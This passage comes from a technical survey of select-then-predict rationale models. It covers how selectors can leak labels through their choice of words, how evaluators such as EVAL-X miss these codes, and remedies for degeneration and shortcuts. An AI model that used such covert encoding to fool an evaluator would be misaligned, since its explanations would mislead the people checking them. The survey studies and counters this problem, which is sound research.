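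The table gives their results on images of handwritten digits. L2X and INVASE are earlier methods that train the selector and predictor together. BASE-X also trains them together but otherwise uses the same optimisation as REAL-X, so comparing BASE-X with REAL-X isolates the effect of joint training.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
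| L2X, keeping one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. L2X's selector had in effect classified the digit itself and encoded the result as a pixel position. REAL-X still loses seven points, perhaps because its selector exploits mistakes that only its own predictor makes.

The separation has drawbacks. On one synthetic task, 10.7% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, against 1.3% for BASE-X. With text, rationale length is also a problem. Random masks that keep each token of a 145-token review with probability one half almost always leave between 54 and 91 tokens, so the predictor would almost never be trained on a 14-token rationale. Drawing a new masking rate for each text, as Madsen and colleagues did, would fix this. With that change, the separation carries over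 to text fairly well.

FRESH lacks this protection because its second classifier can learn any code for the class in the rationales it trains on. The attribution scores used to select those rationales may well contain such a code. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) found that the order of such scores can carry information about the class in small logic tasks.

### A code made of sensible words

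Hsia and colleagues tested whether EVAL-X detects leakage in movie reviews. Their selector took a classifier's predicted label and kept the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. It used no information about how the classifier had reached its decision.

| Words kept | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

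The classifier itself was right 92.5% of the time, and Hsia and colleagues counted a method as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% below that. Their selector went undetected when it chose ten or more words. EVAL-X would have detected a selector that signals the label with a full stop or a comma, but it doesn't detect one that predicts the label first and then selects words of praise or blame to match. This is easier to do with words than with single pixels, because most long reviews contain some praise and some blame.

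In a TU Delft master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) uses the same comparison to measure unfaithfulness. The degree of unfaithfulness is the accuracy of the jointly trained predictor minus that of a predictor trained without the selector, when both read the same rationales. For the punctuation code, this is 100 − 50 = 50 percentage points. Holvoet also adds a loss term that penalises the gap during training.

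The definition allows the outside predictor to be a classifier trained on full texts. Such a classifier may fail on short rationales only because they are unlike its training texts, and the measure would then overstate the problem. A predictor trained on random masks would give a fairer test, though it would also give the wrong result for Hsia and colleagues' selector.

### When the selector depends on the label

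*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses "label leakage" in a narrower sense. Many attribution methods explain one class at a time, so the highlighted words depend on the class being explained. If that class is the true label, the highlights can predict it better than the full text does. In the paper's example, a hospital note contains "denies chest pain". Given the full note, the patient has a 55% chance of being readmitted, but without "denies" the chance appears to be 80%.

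If the selection depends only on the input text, it provably can't predict the label better on average than the full text can. For any given text, no set of probabilities predicts the label better on average than the true probabilities for that text, so a prediction based on the selection can at best match them.

The proof doesn't rule out the punctuation code, because the theorem only limits how well a selection can predict. The selector in that code uses only the review, never the true label, and its predictor does no better than a good full-text classifier would. But the selected punctuation doesn't show what in the review led to the prediction.

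Words selected without access to the true label can still mislead readers about a single text. If a classifier is only 52% confident and the highlighted words all support its prediction, the case looks much stronger than it is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath recommend choosing words that keep the probabilities of all labels close to those from the full text. Under this rule, "denies" should stay. The rule also applies to language, but keeping evidence for and against the prediction makes rationales longer.

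### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the wider problem. Let $v$ be the set of positions that the selector keeps, $a$ the values found there, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. A selector encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$p(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq p(y \mid x_v = a).$$

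Both sides use the fact that the review contains these words, but the left side also uses the fact that the selector chose them. For the full stop, the left side is 1 for the positive label and the right side is 0.5.

The definition also covers the missing troponin value and the dominant selector, but it is strict enough to include selectors that few readers would object to. Suppose 70% of reviews containing "nice" are positive, and a selector keeps the strongest opinion word in each review. If it keeps "nice", the review contains no "awful", so the chance of a positive label might rise to 85%. Because the choice of word changes that chance, the selector encodes.

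Puli and colleagues then asked which tests notice encoding. Hooker and colleagues' retraining test can give an encoding selector a perfect score. EVAL-X can't, because its best possible score always belongs to a selector that doesn't encode. But it may still rank an encoding selector above an honest one when neither is perfect. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, I(E_v; y \mid x_v),$$

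averaged over selections. EVAL-X is here the average log-probability of the correct label, so guessing between two labels scores −0.69. With $\alpha = 20$, the value they used, the punctuation code would score $-0.69 - 20 \times 0.69 = -14.6$.

The scores were tested on images made of four patches. The two patches on the left show a colour, and the two on the right each show a cat or a dog. The colour determines which of the two animal photographs sets the label.

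| What the selector keeps | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same photograph | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the photograph the colour points to | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position stands for the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the third selector above the second, although the third leaves out the colour it used. STRIPE-X reverses the order. With a large enough $\alpha$, however, STRIPE-X also ranks the selector that kept "nice" below one that always keeps the first word of a review, so its ranking is only useful alongside a measure of how informative the words are.

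Puli and colleagues also found that REAL-X encodes when it can keep only one patch. On these images, it always made the third choice in the table. This happened because one patch couldn't include both the colour and the photograph, not because the predictor had learned a code. Requiring short rationales could force the same kind of omission in text.

Their one experiment on language used template reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment and for every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the movie but left out the second sentence, which determined which of the two adjectives applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

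For this calculation they used the five most common selections. In free text almost every selection is unique, so it is much harder to estimate how likely a selector was to choose exactly those words. Puli and colleagues warn that a poor estimate can make a selector appear to give away the answer through its choice of words when it doesn't.

### Switches and random replacements

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) extend the problem to what they call switch features, which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is above. Temperature is relevant every day, but only through which side of 20°C it falls on.

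Most selectors replace a dropped feature with a fixed value such as zero. Suppose the prediction depends on whether the day is warm. A faithful selector would keep the temperature every day. Another selector drops it on warm days, and the predictor learns that a blank means "warm". Both lead to the same predictions, but the second has a smaller length penalty because it keeps one feature fewer on warm days. Ellinson and colleagues prove from this that the usual loss favours the wrong selector.

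A selector can therefore miss a switch at least as often as its most common range occurs, without losing accuracy. If cold and warm days are equally common, it can miss the switch at least 50% of the time. This is a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate, because other tricks may hide the switch more often. A trained selector may miss it less often, because training may fail to find the trick.

Their remedy, also called Hide&Seek, replaces dropped values with random draws. For feature $j$ the predictor receives

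$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j,$$

where $m_j$ is a mask value between 0 and 1 and $\hat{x}_j$ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen example. A dropped temperature thus becomes the temperature of some other day. The formula is smooth, so selector and predictor can train together by ordinary gradients. The length penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of training time, which lets the model learn to predict before it has to economise.

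They tested it on synthetic data with 11 features. One feature acts as a switch and is equally likely to fall in either of two ranges. The results are medians of 20 runs.

| Method | How often it identified the switch | Relevant features found, over three switch tasks | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 79 minutes |
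| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 3 seconds |

INVASE comes very close to the predicted 50%, and the switch accounts for nearly all the relevant features it missed. REAL-X does perfectly here, most likely because it could keep as many features as it needed, but in Puli and colleagues' tests its selections encoded the answer.

Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is impossible in an ideal version of the method, with masks of zeros and ones and replacements drawn to fit the kept values. They treat the choice of what to replace as fixed, but a selector's choice depends on the data, an objection they raise themselves against another way of drawing replacements. Suppose the label equals a single yes-or-no input, and the selector replaces the input only when it is "no". Half the replacements will be "yes". If the predictor receives "no", the input must have been replaced, so the label is certainly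 "no". If it receives "yes", the label is "yes" two times in three. The predictor still receives about 0.31 bits of information about the label, compared with 1 bit when the replacement is a fixed blank. But accuracy falls to 75%, so training now favors keeping the input, which would explain why the method works so well in practice.

The other experiments were less one-sided. On credit card data with artificial labels, Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the relevant features in the switch tasks, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. With 89 extra noise features, its F1 on the switch tasks was 66% to 77%, and INVASE beat it on one of those tasks. Ellinson and colleagues also applied it to handwritten digits and to gene activity in breast tumours, where no one knows the correct selection, but they ran no experiments on text.

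### Random replacements in a sentence

Random replacements are hard to spot in a table of numbers because, as Ellinson and colleagues point out, a predictor would first have to learn how all the features vary together. But a pretrained language model has already learned which words go together. Suppose a selector keeps "ruby red-amber" from "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the other words are replaced with words from the same positions in other reviews. The result might be "bottle the of ruby red-amber had", where the replacements are obvious. The predictor can again tell which words were kept, so the selector can still use that choice to signal the answer.

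A language model could supply replacements that fit, but it would have to run throughout training. In a table, each column has a fixed role, so a predictor can learn to ignore an irrelevant one, but a word's position in a text doesn't fix its role. Suppose 14 words of a review are real and 131 are invented. If the mask is completely hidden, the predictor can't tell them apart, so an invented "murky" counts as much as a real "ruby" and the invented words would outweigh the rationale. Showing the predictor the mask would let it separate them, but the choice of words could then give away the answer again.

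Hide&Seek's partial masks are also a problem. A mixture of 40% "caramel" and 60% "bottle" is not the embedding of any word. The method counts a feature as selected only above 0.5, so "caramel" would reach the predictor without appearing in the rationale.

REAL-X avoids this conflict because its predictor is allowed to see the mask. Visible gaps do no harm if the predictor was trained on gaps unrelated to the label. Separate training on random masks is therefore the more promising remedy for text, although the selector can still base its decision on one word and show the predictor another.

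## Why does joint training settle on meaningless words, and what prevents it?

Jethani and colleagues proved that for some tasks, the best solution to the training objective is to signal the label through the choice of words. But what happens in the first passes through the data can also lead training to settle on meaningless words, even when better ones would give a lower loss.

An untrained selector keeps words more or less at random. Suppose it happens to keep the full stop slightly more often in positive beer reviews, so that 55% of the reviews where it keeps one are positive. The predictor learns to assign "positive" a probability of 0.55 when it receives only a full stop. Keeping the full stop then gives a cross-entropy of 0.60 in a positive review and 0.80 in a negative one. Training therefore pushes the selector to keep full stops in positive reviews and drop them in negative ones,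 which it can learn to do because it reads the whole text. As the imbalance grows, the predictor becomes more confident, and training pushes the selector harder in the same direction. Meanwhile, keeping "ruby" may bring little benefit, because the predictor has rarely received it.

This failure is called degeneration. Later papers credit its discovery to Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019). *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* pointed out that nothing controlled the information a selector left out.

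### How a poor choice locks in

The selector can also get stuck on words that do carry some meaning. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) describes interlocking, in which the predictor's fit to early selections stops the selector from switching to better ones. In the paper's example, the selector keeps one of two sentences. In our beer review, let A be the sentence about colour, which is better evidence for the appearance rating, and B the one about taste. The table gives the loss for each combination, using the paper's numbers.

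| | Predictor fits A | Predictor fits B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps B | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector keeps B and the predictor fits B, which gives a loss of 2. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both switch together.

Yu and colleagues prove that this problem is built into the objective. Let $\pi$ be the probability of keeping A. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in $\pi$:

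$$\pi + 20(1-\pi) \ \text{ if it fits A}, \qquad 10\pi + 2(1-\pi) \ \text{ if it fits B}.$$

With the better of the two predictors at each $\pi$, the loss starts at 2, rises to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, and falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. Allowing more predictors would lower the peak, but the lower edge of any set of straight lines is concave, so the low points would still be at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice. A selector that starts near the wrong end tends to stay there.

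To provoke interlocking, the researchers first trained a predictor for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on only the opening sentences of beer reviews, which usually describe appearance. They then trained the whole model to predict the palate rating. The plain select-then-predict model kept the first sentence in every test review. Its F1 against human highlights was 0.6 out of 100, yet its accuracy was 75.6%. In another test, they put a comma or full stop at the start of each review, with the choice of mark matching the label 80% of the time. The plain model trained on aroma kept the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews, although a model could exceed 80% accuracy using the real evidence.

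Selections narrow in ordinary training too. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information Criterion for Rationalization*, compared the selector's choices at consecutive training steps. After about 100 epochs on beer appearance, only about two tokens per review changed from one step to the next. Overlap with human highlights had stopped improving. Training accuracy kept rising, but validation accuracy did not. They explain this by splitting the loss into two parts:

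$$H_c(Y, \hat{Y} \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat{Y} \mid Z)\big).$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale $Z$ is known. The second measures how poorly the predictor has learned to interpret that rationale. The selector can therefore favor a less informative phrase that the predictor has learned to interpret better. In hotel reviews, trained predictors were sometimes less accurate on human highlights than on the selector's words, as this account predicts. But the test assumes that the highlights are the most informative words, which may be false if the data contain shortcuts.

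### Did the selector add a correlation, or did the predictor memorise?

Liu and colleagues, whose model chose a single full stop as its rationale, tested whether a predictor can fit noise. They trained a selector only to meet targets for length and continuity, so it kept about 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data for aroma, close to that of a classifier trained on full texts, but it did not generalise well to validation reviews. The full-text classifier was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, where guessing would give 50%.

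Liu and colleagues conclude that a selector can add a correlation that the dataset doesn't contain, much as in Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding. The full stop shows that this is possible, but plain overfitting explains the experiment better. If the selector had created a stable correlation, that correlation should also have appeared in the validation reviews, which the same selector processed. This selector also received no labels, so its choices could match them only by chance. The predictor had about 30,000 training fragments of roughly 14 tokens each, nearly all probably unique, and may have memorised their labels. Liu and colleagues partly agree, since they attribute the poor validation result to trivial patterns that make overfitting easier.

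The fragments may also reveal more than the 58% figure suggests, because the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments, and unfamiliar input alone can lower accuracy.

Liu, Deng and colleagues ran a similar experiment that points to memorisation. They trained a predictor for 300 epochs on a random 12.5% of each appearance review, but kept drawing new fragments. They then trained a selector to work with this predictor, and the model failed completely. They attribute the failure to the low share of useful words, since only about 18% of a review concerns appearance, but random fragments that never change have the same low share. In the 95% experiment, the fragments were probably easy to memorise because they changed little between epochs, as a strict length target favours settled masks. The two experiments used different ratings, so the comparison is not exact. A direct test would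 be to shuffle the labels and train on the same fragments again. If accuracy still reached 95%, memorisation alone could explain it.

The failure also points to a risk in training a predictor separately on random masks, as REAL-X does to prevent label leakage. If the masks always keep only an eighth of the text, the predictor may have too little to learn from. This is another reason to vary the share of text kept, as Madsen and colleagues did.

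Memorisation harms the selector even if no lasting code develops. Once the predictor fits the noise, the training loss is low and provides little signal for improving the selector's choice of words.

### An attacker that looks for codes

Liu and colleagues' remedy, A2I, adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a lone full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick the full stop from a negative review. The predictor then receives an extra loss, called the instruction, that pushes its answer for the attacker's words towards 50/50. With two labels, training alternates between

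$$\min_a \ \mathrm{CE}\big(1-y,\ f(a(X))\big)$$

and

$$\min_{s,f}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ f(s(X))\big) + \min_f\ \mathrm{CE}\big((\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\ f(a(X))\big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $s$ the selector, $a$ the attacker and $f$ the predictor.

The attacker can also pick real evidence, such as praise for the foam in an otherwise negative review. If such praise occurs in a share $P_1$ of positive reviews and $P_2$ of negative ones, Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor will give it a probability of "positive" equal to

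$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}.$$

With shares of 90% and 30%, this is 0.875. They point out that it never falls below 0.75 if the praise is at least as common in positive reviews. However, the formula also gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review. By this calculation, the code still has some use under the instruction, but the full stop has a loss of 0.29, compared with 0.13 for the praise, so the selector now does better with real evidence. The advantage shrinks when the same kind of evidence is common in reviews with the opposite label.

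A2I raised F1 against human highlights on beer appearance from 48.8 to 57.8 when the model kept about 10% of the text. Even a perfect selection of that length would score only about 70, because the highlights cover 18.5% of the text. F1 also rose in the other eight beer comparisons with the plain model, by 0.9 to 7.6 points. The attacker often succeeded against the plain model but only about half the time against A2I. Part of that drop results directly from training A2I's predictor to answer 50/50 on the attacker's words.

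All these text results come from one random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that testing several datasets and rationale lengths makes up for this. Liu, Deng and colleagues retested A2I with five seeds, keeping about 15% of the text, and compared it with their own method, VER. Wei Liu is the first author of both papers. The table gives average F1 against human highlights.

| Reviews and aspect | Plain model | A2I | VER |
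|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Beer, palate | 51.2 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Hotel, location | 52.6 | 53.1 | 56.1 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 38.3 |

A2I's average gain here is about 1.5 points. The plain model's aroma score had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across seeds, so a single run could easily exaggerate or hide a gain of that size. The retest used a different rationale length and settings tuned for the plain model, which may also have put A2I at a disadvantage.

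During training, VER randomly swaps tokens in the rationale for others from the same review. Each token has a 0.3 probability of being swapped, so a 20-word rationale loses six of its words on average. The predictor thus learns to interpret rationales close to the selector's current choice, without training on the entirely random fragments that failed earlier. The swaps also make rationales harder to memorise, so VER's success fits the overfitting explanation.

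### Using the rest of the text during training

Yu, Chang and colleagues first addressed this problem with three-player training. The third player is trained to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out, and the selector is trained to prevent this. Selecting only a full stop then works poorly, because the third player can predict the label from the omitted phrase about colour. Their selector also predicts the label and uses that prediction to choose words. This may help it find evidence, but it is close to the hidden decision that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

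Three-player training has had mixed results. In the 2021 comparison by Yu and colleagues, it scored higher than the plain model on beer aroma (66.7 against 65.9) and movie reviews (28.0 against 24.1), but lower on beer appearance (68.2 against 72.8).

That comparison also introduced A2R, which adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through soft attention. The attention weights also determine which words the ordinary predictor receives. The selector learns from the soft predictor's loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two predictors. Because attention gives every sentence some weight, the selector can learn to choose a useful sentence it had previously neglected. Yu and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the soft predictor's loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima. They discard the soft predictor after training, so the finished model still predicts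 only from the selected words.

A2R raised F1 from 3.4 to 53.2 in the aroma test with misleading punctuation. In the palate test, it did not recover from 20 epochs of pretraining on first sentences, and both models scored 0.6. The soft version also failed there without the disagreement penalty. The researchers suspect that the pretrained predictor's gradients had become too small for it to learn anything new. On ordinary beer reviews, A2R improved F1 by 7.0 points on palate and 4.1 on aroma, but by only 0.1 on appearance.

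*FR* (2022) proposes a simpler change, in which the selector and predictor share one encoder, the network that turns tokens into vectors. The encoder processes the full review for the selector and, separately, the rationale for the predictor, so the predictor still receives only the rationale. Because the same parameters must work for both the selector and the predictor, it should be harder for the predictor to specialise in uninformative fragments.

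In *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, Hu and Yu (2024) list FR's F1 scores as 82.8 on beer appearance, 73.4 on smell and 67.0 on palate. Their own version of the plain model scored 70.3, 58.8 and 50.6. FR's advantage seems to depend on rationale length. When Liu and colleagues kept about 10% of the text, FR scored 50.8 on appearance and the plain model scored 48.8.

DR, a method from 2023, gives the selector and predictor different learning rates without changing the network's architecture. If the predictor learns more slowly, it fits less of the early noise before the selector improves. But it also takes longer to learn to recognise good evidence, so the right balance may depend on the dataset.

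### One network, or a teacher

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the problem by not training the classifier on rationales. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, a single network classifies the full text and outputs a soft mask for each label. To train the masks, they blend the words outside the mask with an uninformative embedding and pass the result back through the network, which should still predict the correct label. They also pass through a copy with the words inside the mask blended out instead, and the network should then give that label a low probability. The classifier never learns from these altered copies, so it can't adapt to a code in them. However, like YOFO, this method lacks the select-then-predict guarantee.

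The network classified movie reviews with an F1 of 0.975, against 0.930 for a plain select-then-predict model. Its overlap with human highlights was 0.544 when it selected as many tokens as the annotators had. A2R scored 0.486, three-player training 0.465 and the plain model 0.508, so neither older remedy improved on it in this test. On abstracts about invasive species, which are harder to classify, the new network scored 0.416, against 0.264 to 0.286 for the other three.

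Brinner and Zarrieß also measured comprehensiveness on movie reviews, which was 0.851 for their model and 0.210 for the plain model. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because their training directly rewards a drop in confidence when the selected words are removed, while the plain model's predictor never trained on the leftover text used in the test.

Dai and Goebel keep the select-then-predict design but train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Their method, REKD, penalizes the student when its selection probabilities or label predictions differ from the teacher's, while still training it on the true labels. They expected small models to need the most help with the chicken-and-egg problem. When the models read only 10% of each IMDB movie review, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points for the largest BERT model and 1.4 for the smallest.

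With a teacher, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.2% and a medium-sized model's from 88.1% to 90.6%, averaged over ten seeds. Both did better than the same networks trained on full reviews without a teacher, which reached 87.7% and 88.9%. That advantage can't be credited to the selected words alone, because the full-text models had no teacher to imitate. Dai and Goebel argue that imitation makes it harder for a student to invent its own code, but a student could also copy a code from its teacher. They acknowledge that such hidden signals remain possible in this kind of model.

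### What overlap and accuracy can miss

Most of these remedies are judged mainly by overlap with human highlights, which measures plausibility. Dai and Goebel object to treating this overlap as an objective standard. Suppose a model learns from biased data to predict cancer from a hospital's name. Selecting the name as the rationale would score badly against human highlights, but it would accurately show what the predictor used, so people would know not to trust the predictor. Dai and Goebel therefore prefer to measure accuracy at a fixed rationale length.

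Hu and Yu's experiments show the weakness of relying on accuracy. They first trained a selector to keep or drop a review's first token depending on the label, then trained the full model as usual. Their method, G-RAT, adds a module that reads the full text during training. Early on, the module's attention weights, with random noise added, guide the selector, and later its predictions guide the predictor. In the table, the percentage after each aspect is how accurately the selector signalled the label before joint training began. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1 against human highlights.

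| Starting selector | Plain model | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palate, 55% | 59.1 / 0.2 | 73.3 / 26.5 | 82.2 / 62.1 |
| Palate, 65% | 83.7 / 0.2 | 85.7 / 0.3 | 83.7 / 59.6 |
| Smell, 75% | 79.4 / 1.9 | 81.8 / 1.8 | 82.5 / 58.5 |
| Palate, 80% | 81.3 / 0.2 | 83.9 / 0.2 | 86.9 / 0.2 |

In the last row, all three models classify well from words that have almost nothing to do with palate. G-RAT resists the broken selector much longer than the others, but it also fails when the initial code is strong enough. Because the selectors were broken deliberately, the table doesn't show how often ordinary training ends this way.

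High overlap with human highlights doesn't rule out the same problem. When Hu and Yu repeated the test for appearance with the 80% selector, the plain model still had an F1 of 69.8. They explain that the first token usually lies in the sentence about appearance, so a selector could use it to signal the label and still agree well with the highlights.

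## Does the most predictive selection avoid shortcuts?

Better training can help a selector find the words that best predict the label, but those words may be a shortcut. For example, comments on smell may predict the appearance rating better than comments on appearance do, and the usual objective then rewards a selector for keeping the comments on smell.

### When smell is the better clue to appearance

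That objective is the maximum mutual information criterion, or MMI. Among all rationales $Z$ within the length limit, it favours the one with the largest

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. Models rarely compute this quantity. They minimise the cross-entropy, whose lowest possible value for a given selection is $H(Y \mid Z)$. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, if both networks are flexible enough, the best solution to joint training is also the best one by MMI.

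Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive about appearance and half are negative, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Each review has one sentence about smell and one about appearance. The smell sentence matches the appearance label in 90% of reviews. The appearance sentence matches it in only 85%, perhaps because some reviewers describe colours without saying whether they like them. With $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, the two sentences carry

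$$1 - H(0.9) = 0.53 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - H(0.85) = 0.39 \text{ bits}.$$

If the length limit allows one sentence, MMI picks the one about smell. Nothing in the formula depends on what a sentence is about.

In reviews where smell and appearance are unrelated, the smell sentence matches the label only half the time, so the model's accuracy falls to 50%. The model is still 90% confident in every answer, which gives an average cross-entropy of 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for always giving each label a probability of 50%. A model that used the appearance sentence would still be right 85% of the time.

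The numbers are invented, but they are close to those for real beer ratings. The average correlation between two ratings is 63.5%, and the highest that Lei and colleagues report is 79.1%, between taste and the overall score. If every rating were either good or bad, each half the time, two ratings with these correlations would agree in about 82% and 90% of reviews, respectively.

Lei and colleagues built their less correlated subsets by fitting a linear model for each aspect that predicts its rating from the other four. They then selected the reviews with the largest errors, stopping when the correlation in the subset began to rise sharply. They left taste out of their tests because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 50%. The filter works only because every review has ratings for the other aspects, and most datasets have no such ratings for their shortcuts.

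### Looking for a relationship that stays the same

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a sharper example of the problem. A review's description of the smell, its overall verdict and its description of the palate each match the smell label 90% of the time, so MMI does not favor the description of the smell over the other two.

Their method, InvRat, needs training data split into environments, groups of reviews that differ, for example, in the brand of beer. The relationship between the smell passage and the smell label should be the same in every environment, while other relationships may change. In the example, they raise the share of favourable smell passages from 50% to 60% in a second environment. The chance of a positive label stays at 90% when the smell passage is favourable, but rises to about 92.6% when the overall verdict is favourable.

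InvRat trains two predictors on the rationale, and only one of them also receives the environment. If knowing the environment improves the predictions, the rationale's relationship to the label must vary. In the simplest version, the selector minimises

$$L_i + \lambda\,(L_i - L_e),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss without the environment and $L_e$ the loss with it.

In the worked example, suppose smell matches the appearance label in 95% of reviews in one environment and 85% in the other, which still averages 90%. Appearance matches it in 85% of reviews in both. If the selector keeps the smell sentence, the loss is 0.469 bits for a predictor that doesn't see the environment and 0.448 for one that does, a gap of 0.021. The appearance sentence has no gap, but its loss is higher, at 0.610. InvRat therefore selects the appearance sentence only if $\lambda$ is above about 6.7. With a wider split of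 99% and 81%, a $\lambda$ of 1.9 is enough. If smell matches the label equally often in both environments, no value of $\lambda$ makes InvRat select the appearance sentence.

InvRat adapts a general training method called invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that a single classifier can use optimally in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues stress that it depends on the shortcut varying between environments, and they built their training sets so that it would. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) makes the same assumption when applying InvRat to toxic language.

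Chang and colleagues tested accuracy on shifted data. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of IMDB movie reviews so that the mark matched the label in 90% of reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the two halves of the test data, it matched in only 10% and 30% of reviews.

| Method | Test accuracy | Test reviews with the planted mark in the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain select-then-predict model | 72.25% | 78.24% |
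| InvRat | 87.05% | 0.00% |

This gain is large, but the conditions were favourable. The environments differed in exactly the feature that InvRat had to reject. The researchers also chose the settings for both methods using validation reviews in which the mark was uninformative, and such data may not exist in practice.

Their beer experiment is closer to a real problem. They trained on the half of the reviews in which the other ratings best predict the target rating, and validated on the other half, where the correlations are weaker. With 20-word rationales for appearance, InvRat raised F1 against human highlights from the plain model's 12.3 to 53.5, but raised validation accuracy only from 77.7% to 81.3%. Over three aspects and three rationale lengths, the average gain in accuracy was about two points. Three-player training, which doesn't target shortcuts in the data, was at least as accurate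 as InvRat in seven of the nine cases. In the 20-word appearance test, it reached 82.6% accuracy with an F1 of 14.5.

Selecting the right passage therefore made little difference to accuracy on these reviews, probably because the aspects were still correlated enough for the wrong passage to predict the label. The accuracies are slightly inflated, since Chang and colleagues report each model's best accuracy on the validation set.

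Chang and colleagues say that InvRat can rule out unwanted features without knowing them beforehand. The training objective doesn't need that knowledge, but they split the beer data into environments using the ratings of the other aspects, which relied on knowing where the shortcut was. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* and cite a theoretical result that finding a split that eliminates every shortcut is almost impossible.

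### Adjusting for a common cause

Smell and appearance may go together because both depend on something else, such as the quality of the brewery. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Inter_RAT, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a standard correction called backdoor adjustment:

$$P(Y \mid do(Z)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid Z, u)\,P(u).$$

The left side is the probability of the label if we set $Z$ directly instead of observing it. The right side computes this probability by comparing reviews with the same value $u$ of the confounder, then averaging over all values of $u$.

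*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the correction with an example. Half the beers come from a reputable brand. Comments on taste and appearance each match the brand's reputation 90% of the time, and the appearance label matches the comments on appearance 90% of the time. A beer with favourable comments on taste then has a 75.6% chance of a positive appearance label. But the chance is 82% within reputable brands and 18% within the others, regardless of the comments on taste. The adjusted probability is the average of these, 50%, so taste no longer seems to matter. For favourable comments on appearance, the adjusted probability is still 90%.

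The correction requires a measure of the confounder. Liu and colleagues object that datasets usually don't record it, and a stand-in that captures only part of it would remove only part of the shortcut's apparent effect.

Zhang and colleagues' causal rationalization, also from 2023, tests whether each token is sufficient and necessary for the label. Roughly, a token is necessary if the label would change without it. The method needs neither environments nor a recorded confounder, but the data don't include the altered reviews, so a model has to infer their labels. Liu and colleagues add that testing tokens separately takes too much computation for all but very short texts. With BERT and rationales of 10% of the text, the method raised F1 against human highlights from 25.2 to 39.0 on beer appearance and from 32.0 to 49.1 on aroma. Accuracy rose by 0.9 and 2.5 points, respectively.

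### Checking what the unselected words add

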